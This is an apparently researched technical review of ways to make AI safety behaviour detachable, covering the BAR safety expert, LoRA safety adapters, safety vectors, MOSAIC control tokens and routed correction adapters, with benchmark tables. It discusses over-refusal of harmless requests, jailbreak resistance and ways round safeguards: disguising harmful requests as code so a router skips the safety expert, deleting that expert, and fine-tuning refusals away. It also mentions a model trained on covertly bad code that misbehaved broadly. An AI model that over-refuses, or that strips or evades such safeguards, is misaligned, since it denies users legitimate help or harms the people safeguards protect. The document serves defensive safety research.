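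Fine-tuning also includes general conversation and instruction data, even for the specialist experts. Without that data, the mathematics expert's chat score was 15.7 instead of 40.9.

Step 3 makes the experts less separate than they are in FlexOlmo. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes the attention weights that every expert uses, and the averaging in step 4 keeps some of that change in the finished model, where it would remain even if the mathematics expert were later deleted. The safety expert had no reinforcement learning, so deleting it would leave traces only in the embeddings and output layer.

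### What separate training gained and lost

Morrison and colleagues started from a 7-billion-weight chat model based on Ai2's Olmo 2 and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They ran 19 tests in seven categories. The overall score is the plain average of the category scores, including knowledge and reasoning, which barely changed under BAR.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
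|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Training on new subjects in sequence | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| BTX, five experts | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
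| Averaging whole models, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Averaging whole models after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR's lead over retraining without mid-training comes from mathematics and code. It is behind on the other five categories combined. BAR's experts had mid-training in mathematics and code, while the retrained model had none, so this comparison mixes the effect of separate training with the effect of more data. With mid-training too, the retrained model finished 1.4 points ahead of BAR. This retraining requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the data, which most people who adapt a released model don't have.

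The drop in chat performance is the most worrying result for versatility. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, the win rate was 20.0% for the starting model, 11.4% for BAR and 17.0% for the model retrained without mid-training. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions on matters such as length and format, they scored 77.8, 66.0 and 70.8 respectively.

BAR keeps the anchor to preserve these abilities, but freezing its weights preserves only the anchor's own computation. In the finished model, the anchor's output is one of five in a weighted sum, and its inputs come from attention layers that reinforcement learning has altered. The other four experts learned conversation only from the general examples in their fine-tuning data. A router that gave the anchor nearly all the weight during ordinary conversation might recover some of the loss.

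Differences of about a point between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Morrison and colleagues report two sets of individual test scores for the complete five-expert model that differ by up to about 3 points on a single safety test.

### Adding the safety expert

Morrison and colleagues also built the model up one expert at a time. The last column gives the score on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. A lower score means the model refused more of them.

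| Experts beside the anchor | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 98.8 |
| + code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 98.8 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 98.8 |
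| + safety | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

The safety expert raised the HarmBench score for refusing harmful requests from 62.8 to 90.0, and the score for resisting a collection of "do anything now" jailbreaks from 72.0 to 97.0. Scores for mathematics, code and tool use changed by less than two points. The chat score fell by 1.9 points, entirely because of IFEval, while AlpacaEval rose by a point. Most of the total chat loss had come earlier, with the mathematics and code experts, so it isn't an alignment tax in the usual sense.

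The safety expert also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks from about 1% to 12%. These requests are one of the five tests in the safety average, so the average's rise from 74.9 to 94.0 hides this change. The model retrained without mid-training scored 98.8 on the harmless requests, almost 11 points above BAR. On the four tests of harmful requests, BAR averaged 95.5 and the retrained model 91.4. BAR therefore leads by 1.2 points in overall safety because it refuses harmful requests more reliably, even though it also refuses considerably more harmless ones. An operator whose users rarely ask for anything harmful might prefer the retrained model.

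There is also some interference between the ability experts that the averages don't show. As Morrison and colleagues added the other three experts to the mathematics expert, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6. The score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 75.8 to 80.8, so the category average stayed nearly level. Their claim that the experts do not interfere with one another is too strong for the harder problems.

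### Replacing one expert

BAR's clearest practical benefit is the ability to update one subject at a time. When Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the joined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, while safety fell by 0.3 points, mathematics by 0.4 and tool use by 0.3. Adding reinforcement learning to an older mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2 and safety by 1.1 points.

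These are small side effects for such large changes. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of a safe Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning all its weights on 100 harmless examples. BAR trains the new mathematics or code expert beside the anchor in a model that doesn't contain the safety expert, so this training can't change the safety expert's weights. Only the shared layers and the router differ afterwards.

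That protection applies to updates that follow BAR's procedure. An operator who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it in the ordinary way would change the safety expert along with the rest of the model. Morrison and colleagues reported no tests of such fine-tuning, whether benign or malicious, and their two upgrades covered only mathematics and code. A more useful test of controllability would replace the safety expert with one trained on a different policy, such as a less cautious one for vetted chemists, and check that the model's refusals change as intended while its abilities stay the same.

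The saving in training grows with the number of subjects. Suppose that training one subject costs one unit. When a developer adds a tenth subject, full retraining has to process all ten and costs 10 units, whereas BAR costs about one, plus the short router training. Building up all ten subjects one after another costs BAR about 10 units and full retraining

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55.$$

The actual saving is somewhat smaller, because BAR trains each expert inside a two-expert model, which takes more compute than training an ordinary model of the original size. The developer also has to keep a sample of every subject's fine-tuning data, since the router needs examples from every subject after each change. Changing the anchor requires retraining every expert, so a developer who switches to a better base model loses the saving.

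Running the model also takes more compute. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) lists one full expert in the same kind of model at 4.33 billion weights. At that size, the five-expert BAR has about 25 billion weights, compared with 7 billion for the retrained models, and it has to use all of them for every token to reach its best overall score.

### Why averaging whole models failed

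Averaging takes less compute than any other way of joining separately trained models, and it adds no weights. In the BAR experiment, the averaged model scored 36.9 when the original models had skipped mid-training and 6.5 when they had gone through it. The model that scored 6.5 answered no questions correctly on a broad knowledge test. Its 19.7 on tool use means little, since experts with no training in tool use scored about the same.

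Morrison and colleagues suggest that mid-training had driven the models too far apart. A very small network shows why distance matters. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. One trained version has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, and a second has $a = -2$ and $b = -0.5$. Both return the input unchanged, but their average has $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, so it always returns zero. If the second version had moved only slightly from the first, to $a = 2.2$ and $b = 0.45$, the average would have $a = 2.1$ and $b = 0.475$, which multiplies the input by 0.9975. Averaging two models that do the same job therefore works only while their weights are still arranged in matching ways.

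BAR avoids the collapse by keeping the feed-forward networks, whose weights change most, as separate experts instead of averaging them. It does average the attention weights, but these are frozen in mid-training and change only in reinforcement learning, which used a learning rate of 0.0000006, compared with 0.0009 in mid-training. Only the mathematics and code experts went through reinforcement learning, so the tool-use and safety experts kept the original attention weights. The four versions of the attention weights were so similar that averaging them did little measurable harm. The safety expert scored 94.6 on safety when it ran with only the anchor and 94.0 in the finished model.

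BTX lets each expert's attention weights train freely on its subject, then averages them. This worked much better than averaging whole models. BTX lost more performance than BAR in knowledge, chat and code, but was stronger in mathematics and tool use. Experts trained with fewer restrictions can become better specialists but combine less well.

### Does isolation protect safety?

Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's high safety score to the isolation of its safety expert, which reinforcement learning on mathematics and code cannot alter. That protection follows from the design, but their results only weakly support the claim that such training erodes safety enough to matter in the usual training sequence.

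The mathematics expert raised safety from 51.3 to 75.4 without any safety data (the incremental experiment gives 69.5 for the same pair of experts). Most of the gain seems to come from the general examples mixed into its training data. Safety was 43.2 after fine-tuning on mathematics alone, below the starting model, and 72.7 with general examples included. The code expert scored 65.4 without them and 77.3 with them. The starting model had also trained on similar general examples, so they can't be the whole explanation. Its last training stage was reinforcement learning for following instructions precisely, which may have made it more likely to follow instructions in jailbreaks too. A model can therefore score in the seventies on safety without a safety module, and the safety expert's contribution is closer to 20 points than to 43.

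Reinforcement learning also did little damage to safety in the two experts that Morrison and colleagues tested before and after it. The mathematics expert's safety score rose from 72.7 to 75.4, and the code expert's fell from 77.3 to 75.3. Neither expert had been through dedicated safety training, so each had less safety behavior to lose than a fully trained model. Still, these scores show no sign of a strong tendency for this kind of reinforcement learning to undo refusals.

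The model that trained on the new subjects in sequence should have suffered the most forgetting. It scored 93.1 on safety, less than a point below BAR, with nearly the same amount of over-refusal. Its low scores in mathematics and code suggest that sequential training was a poor way to acquire abilities, but not that it was unsafe. (If safety came last in the sequence, there was no later training to erode it.)

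BAR also has more than three times as many weights as the dense models it beats. A larger model can learn both refusals and mathematics with less competition between them, even if its parts train jointly. The only baseline of similar size is BTX, which also trains its experts separately, and its safety score of 93.9 is practically the same as BAR's. Separating the effect of isolation from that of size would require training a five-expert model jointly on the same data. The FlexOlmo experiments included such a joint model, which outperformed the separately trained one when both used the same data, but they did not include safety tests.

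The strongest remaining evidence for isolation is the model retrained with mid-training, which scored 3.6 points below BAR on safety. The difference could come from erosion, the smaller model or a different balance of data. BAR's main advantage is in upgrades, where its safety score stayed between 92.9 and 94.3 as the experts around the safety expert changed. For a single round of training, careful retraining gives about the same safety and better conversation.

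### Routing as a point of failure

Separate experts protect the weights behind refusal, but the router still has to give those weights enough influence. Take one layer and measure how far each expert's output pushes the model towards refusing. Suppose the safety expert pushes by $+4$ on a harmful request and each of the others by $-1$. If the router gives the safety expert a weight of 0.3, the total is

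$$0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5,$$

and the layer favours refusal. At a weight of 0.15, the total is $0.15 \times 4 - 0.85 \times 1 = -0.25$, and the same safety expert, entirely undamaged, loses to the others. A real model has many layers, and later ones may correct an earlier one, but the danger is the same.

BAR mostly avoids this problem by running every expert on every token. Morrison and colleagues tested what happens with fewer, retraining the router each time for the smaller number:

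| Active experts per token | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

With four experts active, the code score is 48.5, only 1.4 points below the full model. With fewer than four, the mathematics and code scores drop sharply. The mathematics expert and the anchor scored 55.8 in mathematics as a pair, so a router that picked those two for every mathematics problem should have come close to that score. With two experts active, the model scored 23.4, which means the router often picked other experts.

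Safety declined much less. In the same set of runs, the HarmBench score fell from 89.1 with all five experts active to 80.6 with one, so the share of harmful requests that got through rose from about 11% to 19%. An operator who activates fewer experts to save money should therefore repeat the safety tests.

None of the safety tests specifically targeted the router. An attacker might phrase a harmful request as a programming exercise or a function call, hoping the router will give most of the weight to the code or tool-use expert. The router learned from a small sample of ordinary fine-tuning data, which may contain few such requests. A developer could set a minimum weight for the safety expert, though this might increase over-refusal. Anyone who has the model's weights can also delete the safety expert. The incremental experiment suggests this would leave a capable model with a safety score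 of about 75.

Research on ordinary mixture-of-experts models, whose experts train together, gives reason to take routing failures seriously. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes how fine-tuning all the weights can make a model look safer by sending harmful requests to different experts, while leaving the experts that produced the unsafe answers unchanged. A prompt that restores the old route could then bring back the unsafe behaviour. The paper's remedy is to hold the routing fixed while repairing the experts that matter for safety, then train the router to behave consistently.

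Later fine-tuning can cause the opposite problem, in which the safe experts remain but harmful requests stop reaching them. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found that the routing of harmful requests drifted in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, after fine-tuning on a summarising task. The drift was largest in the upper layers, and existing defences did not prevent it. The paper's defence keeps the routing of harmful requests close to that of the original safe model. BAR's router could drift in the same way if someone fine-tuned the finished model. Gradient routing, which lets each kind of training data update only chosen weights, has no learned router that could drift, because the developer decides which modules run.

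### Experts without assigned subjects, and smaller experts

FlexOlmo and BAR both require someone to decide in advance what each expert is for. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets the experts' specialisms emerge during pretraining. Its model has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each token can go to any expert, and the experts tend to specialise in surface features such as prepositions or proper names. EMO instead averages the router's scores over a whole document, selects a pool of the highest-scoring experts and sends every token in the document only to experts in that pool. Since a document usually stays on one topic, groups of experts come to specialise in topics such as health or politics. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

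Wang and colleagues trained their model, EMO, on a trillion tokens, then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject. With a quarter of the experts left, scores fell by about 1 percentage point, and with an eighth left, by about 3. An ordinary model trained on the same data lost about 10 and 15 points after the same reductions. With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests, including school mathematics, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9.

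Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in a service for children, or make biomedical experts available only to some users. Their experiments don't test this. They show that a model does almost as well on a subject with only the experts kept for it, but a safety application needs the model to fail at the subject when those experts are deleted. Knowledge of biology, for example, might also be stored in the attention layers, in the one expert that always runs, or in experts for chemistry and medicine. A test would have to delete the biology experts, measure what the model still knows about biology, and then try to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning.

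FlexMoRE makes the experts smaller. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), researchers in Denmark developed it independently because each FlexOlmo expert is as large as a full standalone model, so the combined model grows too big for their partners' machines. Pirchert and colleagues took six finished FlexOlmo experts and subtracted the public expert's weights from each. They compressed each difference into a low-rank adapter, keeping only its strongest directions. The adapters' ranks varied from 1 for the news expert to 2,048 for the mathematics expert.

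The result had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and averaged 47.18 on 120 tasks, compared with 45.46 for the full-sized version. This comparison slightly favours the compressed model, because the researchers chose its ranks using one of the six groups of tests in the average. Five of the six experts improved when compressed, the one trained on Reddit posts by 7%, which suggests that the full-sized experts had learned things that hurt their performance on other tasks. Tasks that depend on recalled facts needed only low ranks, while multi-step reasoning needed high ones, and the mathematics expert lost 1.3% even at rank 2,048.

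Pirchert and colleagues ran no safety tests, so the rank that a safety expert needs is unknown. Guo and colleagues restored refusal in a damaged model with ten examples, which hints that a low rank may be enough. If so, a small adapter or a safety vector (the change in a model's weights from safety training) might replace BAR's 4.33-billion-weight safety expert.

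## Putting safety behaviour in a detachable part

Researchers have also added safety behaviour to finished models without a full-sized expert like BAR's. They have used adapters, arithmetic on the weights and a handful of learned inputs, leaving the main weights largely unchanged.

| Part | What the developer trains | What stays frozen | What happens at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA safety adapter | Two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix | All the original weights | The adapter adjusts the output of the layers it sits in |
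| Safety vector | A copy of a related model, once | The specialised model, until the developer adds the vector | The model runs as usual with slightly different weights |
| Control tokens | A few input vectors for each safety rule | The whole model | Software puts the vectors for the active rules in front of the request |
| Routed correction | A router and one adapter for each kind of harm | The model that writes the draft | The router picks an adapter, which rewrites a harmful draft |

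### Safety training through a LoRA adapter

In symbols, a LoRA adapter with thin matrices $B$ and $A$ turns a weight matrix $W$ into

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix $W$ and a rank-8 adapter, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 1/256 as many. Adding $BA$ into $W$ makes the adapter harder to detach but lets the model run at its original speed.

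At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the layer's output for an input $x$ becomes

$$W'x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how far the input $x$ points along the direction $a$, and the layer shifts its output along $b$ in proportion. If harmful requests point along $a$ and mathematics problems do not, the adapter can produce refusals and leave the model's answers to mathematics problems almost unchanged.

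In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested rank-1 adapters on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They trained on DirectRefusal, the dataset that halved s1.1-32B's reasoning score in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With adapters in the feed-forward networks, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their ability in competition mathematics, science and code. The 14-billion-weight model lost a little on code and the 8-billion-weight model a little on mathematics. Full fine-tuning had changed most layers of the largest model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, far more than refusal seems to need.

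Xue and Mirzasoleiman's study is the most direct evidence that an adapter can avoid the large safety losses seen in reasoning models, but its safety tests were easy. The main one had 310 plainly harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks, arguing that these need other defences, and did not measure over-refusal. The study also did not use reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train reasoning models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites several results in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning under reinforcement learning, but they concern reasoning gains and general preference training, not refusals in reasoning models.

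In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three ordinary chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They trained either rank-8 adapters or all the weights, with and without 12,000 general examples added to the data. The jailbreaks in the table come from a separate test set.

| Safety training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Open-ended answers (out of 10) | Knowledge | Mathematics |
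|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: none | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, general data added | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, general data added | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
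| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

On both models, the adapter protected against jailbreaks better than full fine-tuning with general data did, and it caused almost no loss of ability in conversation or mathematics. Its losses were larger on Mistral-7B, where the knowledge score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 and the score for open-ended answers fell from 6.55 to 6.20. Some of the damage from full fine-tuning is over-refusal. Mou and colleagues read the answers of the models that had collapsed on the knowledge test and found frequent refusals of harmless questions.

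The adapters were not separately tested for over-refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some reassurance, though it used a different safety method and much larger adapters (rank 128, about 5% of the weights). Attack success and accuracy stayed within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning. The compliance rate, where higher means less over-refusal, rose from 95.2% to 97.2% on Llama3-8B and from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma2-9B.

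These results sit awkwardly with a theory that Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer for when LoRA works. In a simplified linear model, they show that the damage to the old ability is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\text{surplus rank}}{\text{intrinsic dimension of the old ability}},$$

where the surplus is the rank beyond what the new task needs, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions over which the old ability spreads. With a surplus of 4, the bound is about 3% of the maximum loss for an ability spread over 118 directions, but 26% for one spread over 15.5. They take reasoning to be high-dimensional and instruction following to be low-dimensional, and so expect LoRA to do badly on chat models. It did do badly on the one they tried, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. But Mou's models are chat models too, and LoRA worked on them. The two studies used different data and tests, and the model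 that failed is far smaller, so its size may explain the failure better than the type of ability does.

Mou and colleagues' explanation is that the adapter changes the weights in directions the model hardly uses for anything else. They compared the eight strongest directions of each weight change with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, so an adapter could score low without having learned to avoid anything. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a separate set of directions in the weights at all. The measured scores do not depend on which explanation is right.

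A low-rank update can still have a broad effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training Qwen2.5 on covertly bad code through low-rank adapters made it misbehave broadly, while full fine-tuning on the same code hardly did. Apparently, a few directions are enough to cause broad misbehaviour, just as they are enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.

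### Adding a safety vector to a specialised model

*SaLoRA* (2025) confirmed that adapters trained for ordinary tasks weaken a model's existing safety, and found that repairs made afterwards restored only part of it. A safety vector is one such repair, and it doesn't require the specialised model's training data.

The idea comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. Subtract a model's weights before some training from its weights afterwards, and the difference is a list of changes, or vector. Adding the vector to a related model tends to strengthen the skill, and subtracting it tends to weaken it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this to safety in a method called RESTA:

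$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{specialised}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues made $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$ by fine-tuning a copy of the safe model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting this copy from the safe model gave them a vector that mostly concerned safety. Subtracting the model from before safety training would have mixed safety with helpfulness, because developers usually train for both together. They set the scale $\gamma$ to 0.5 throughout.

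The choice of scale matters because nobody knows how much safety a given specialisation has removed. Suppose it moved the model backwards along the safety vector by 0.8. Adding the vector at a scale of 0.5 leaves the model 0.3 short of its original safety. A scale of 1.2 overshoots by 0.4, and the model probably refuses more than the original did. If another specialisation had moved the model by only 0.3, a scale of 0.5 would be too much.

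Across versions of Llama-2 specialised in English, Chinese, Hindi, code and mathematics, RESTA cut the average share of harmful answers on three existing tests from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models trained with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On the researchers' own test set, the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.3% for full fine-tuning, but the researchers had drawn the 100 training questions from that set. LoRA damaged safety more than full fine-tuning here, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found on Llama-3.1, so an operator cannot assume that either method is safer.

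Later work shows how narrow the usable range of scales can be. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) computes its correction from a single safety example and tests it on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Above a scale of 0.8, attacks almost stopped working. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse ordinary requests and its task score fell quickly, leaving a usable range of about 1.0 to 1.2. These numbers don't carry over to RESTA, whose vector has a different length, but the pattern probably does.

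The best scale also varies between tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, report that plain task arithmetic left a medical model giving unsafe answers to 23.3% of their test requests, against a target of 3%. Their own method changes the vector and the scale. It trains the safety vector on a linear approximation of the model, in which the effects of two weight changes simply add up:

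$$f(\theta_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f \cdot \delta_1 + \nabla f \cdot \delta_2.$$

A vector learned this way should interfere less with what the specialised model has learned, although the real model is not linear. The method then scales the vector in each part of the model according to how much it conflicts with the specialisation. On medical questions, this gave an unsafe rate of 0.2% and a task score of 0.738, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method.

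*LSSF* (2026) instead adds only the vector's main low-rank components, to disturb the specialised skill less. *ASCENT* (2026) splits the safety-related part of the task's own weight changes into components, estimates whether each helps or harms safety, and suppresses only the harmful ones, since removing every component would discard useful learning. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the best balance between a safety loss and a task loss in ordinary training also differs between tasks. A developer with twenty specialised models should therefore expect to tune the scale for each, testing for both over-refusal and harmful compliance.

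Adding a safety vector to a model doesn't increase the compute needed to run it, since the result is an ordinary set of weights. However, the safe model and the specialised model must have the same architecture, and they must derive from the same original model so that their weights correspond.

### Control tokens for separate safety rules

Adapters and safety vectors usually carry one general policy, but an operator may want several specific rules, such as no gambling content for children and no alcohol content in one country. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule its own small set of control tokens. A language model turns each word of a request into a list of numbers before processing it, and a control token is a list of the same kind that the developer has trained directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so training a rule with five control tokens changes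 only 20,480 numbers. When the model runs, software places the tokens for the active rules in front of the request.

Tokens for different rules have to work together, so training must include combinations of rules. Five rules have 31 possible combinations and ten rules have 1,023. At 100 refusal examples per combination, ten rules would need 102,300 examples. Peng and colleagues avoid this growth by grouping the combinations by size and giving each size a fixed budget. If the ten single rules receive 1,000 examples in total, the 45 pairs together receive at most 1,000, as do the 120 triples, so the total across all ten sizes is at most 10,000.

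Each example pairs a request with a set of active rules. If the request breaks one of them, training raises the probability of a fixed refusal. If it breaks none, training makes the model reproduce a normal answer, and adds a penalty for any change that the control tokens cause:

$$\lambda \sum_{v} p_{\text{without}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{without}}(v)}{p_{\text{with}}(v)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{without}}$ and $p_{\text{with}}$ are the frozen model's next-token probabilities without and with the control tokens. Suppose that without them, the model would begin its answer to a cooking question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If the control tokens change this to 30% and 70%, the sum is about 0.79, but if they change it only to 85% and 15%, the sum is about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the tokens to leave the model's predictions unchanged unless a rule applies.

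MOSAIC's penalty is large whenever the control tokens suppress something the frozen model would often have written. SafeSteer's penalty runs in the opposite direction and stays small when a model stops using good options. MOSAIC should therefore protect variety in open-ended writing better, but Peng's team did not test this.

The benchmark has 500 requests in each of five categories (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) and 500 unrelated ones. Mainstream models answer all of these requests by default, so a refusal shows that the added rule is working. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the held-out fifth of the requests.

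| Method | One rule active: correct refusals (%) | One rule: over-refusal (%) | Four rules active: correct refusals (%) | Four rules: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 76.7 | 10.2 | 44.5 | 13.9 |
| LoRA, preference training | 79.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 28.7 |
| LoRA, supervised fine-tuning | 99.4 | 7.3 | 98.9 | 6.1 |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per rule | 99.8 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

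The broad knowledge score of Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 55.1 or 55.2 with up to three rules active, compared with 55.2 for the untouched model. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 50.7 to as low as 49.4. The control tokens also take up little space compared with the written rules, which took about 100 tokens per category.

MOSAIC has a clear advantage only over prompting. A model fine-tuned with an ordinary LoRA adapter refused nearly as reliably and differed mainly in over-refusal. That difference may come more from MOSAIC's penalty than from its control tokens, and training an adapter with the same penalty would settle this. The drop in over-refusal from 4.3% to 1.8% is also less impressive than it seems, because over-refusal counts refusals in the categories whose rules are switched off, and with four of the five rules active, only one such category remains.

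The training and test requests came from the same process, in which a language model wrote candidates and people helped filter them. None of the requests tried to disguise its subject. A refusal rate near 100% on this benchmark shows that the switch works for cooperative users, but it is little evidence that the switch would work for a teenager who has learned to rephrase requests.

### Correcting a draft after the model has written it

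Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, leave the model free to write whatever it would have written and repair the result. The process has four steps:

1. The frozen model drafts a response.
2. A router, itself an adapter on the same model, reads the draft and assigns it to one of seven classes: no harm, general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour or violence.
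3. If the router finds no harm, the user receives the draft unchanged.
4. Otherwise the system switches on the correction adapter for that class, which rewrites the draft.

The adapters are a type called activated LoRA. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary adapter changes those results, so the model has to reprocess the whole conversation when one is switched on. An activated adapter takes effect only after a special sequence of tokens, so the model can reuse the results stored before that point.

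For training, Campbell and colleagues took pairs of harmful and safe responses from three public datasets, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, and labelled the harms with another model, Granite Guardian. The router scored at least 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. A router built on a model with 2 billion weights did about as well as a prompted model with 12 billion. Because the scoring also used Granite Guardian's labels, it measures agreement with that model, and the prompted models had never seen those labels.

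A larger model compared each correction with the original draft. The table shows how often it preferred the correction on SafeRLHF, as an unweighted average over the six kinds of harm.

| System | Granite 3.3, 2 billion weights (%) | Granite 3.3, 8 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary chat model, prompted to correct the draft | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| Trained correction adapters without the router | 98.7 | 98.7 |
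| Trained correction adapters with the router | 91.3 | 87.8 |

The trained adapters did no better than asking the same model to fix its draft. Adding the router made the results worse, most likely because it sends some harmful drafts to the wrong adapter or to none. The loss was about 2 points on HarmfulQA and larger on BeaverTails, where the 8-billion-parameter system's score for sexual content fell from 81% to 49%.

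The paper's claim to preserve task performance rests on its design, in which the base model doesn't change and a draft that the router passes as harmless keeps its full quality. But Campbell and colleagues report no scores for mathematics, code or conversation, and a false alarm would send a good answer to be rewritten. They acknowledge that, because the judge assessed only harm, a correction could remove the harm but no longer answer the question well.

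In the paper's measurements, the delay before the first token stayed constant over a five-turn conversation, while with ordinary LoRA adapters it grew with the length of the conversation. The speed-up of 7 to 20 times that the paper mentions is an expectation based on earlier work. The user has to wait for the router before seeing anything, and a harmful draft requires a second round of writing. A prompted chat model could reuse its own stored results in the same way, so the case for trained correction adapters would have to rest on harms that the base model corrects badly.

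### When several safety parts act together

Detachable parts are most useful if a developer can train each one alone and combine them freely. Peng and colleagues ran the clearest test of this by training control tokens for each rule separately, then switching several on together. Correct refusals fell to around 50% with two rules active and 33% with three, roughly as expected if one rule dominated and the others stopped working. Training the tokens in combination removed the problem.

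New rules can be added without repeating the joint training, provided that the old rules are present while the new ones train. When the researchers froze the tokens for two rules and trained a third set alongside them, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 99.4% of the requests it should have, and over-refusal fell from 4.3% to 2.1%. On the smaller model, adding two rules one after the other raised over-refusal from 3.3% to 4.2%. Two operators who trained their rules independently could not count on being able to merge them.

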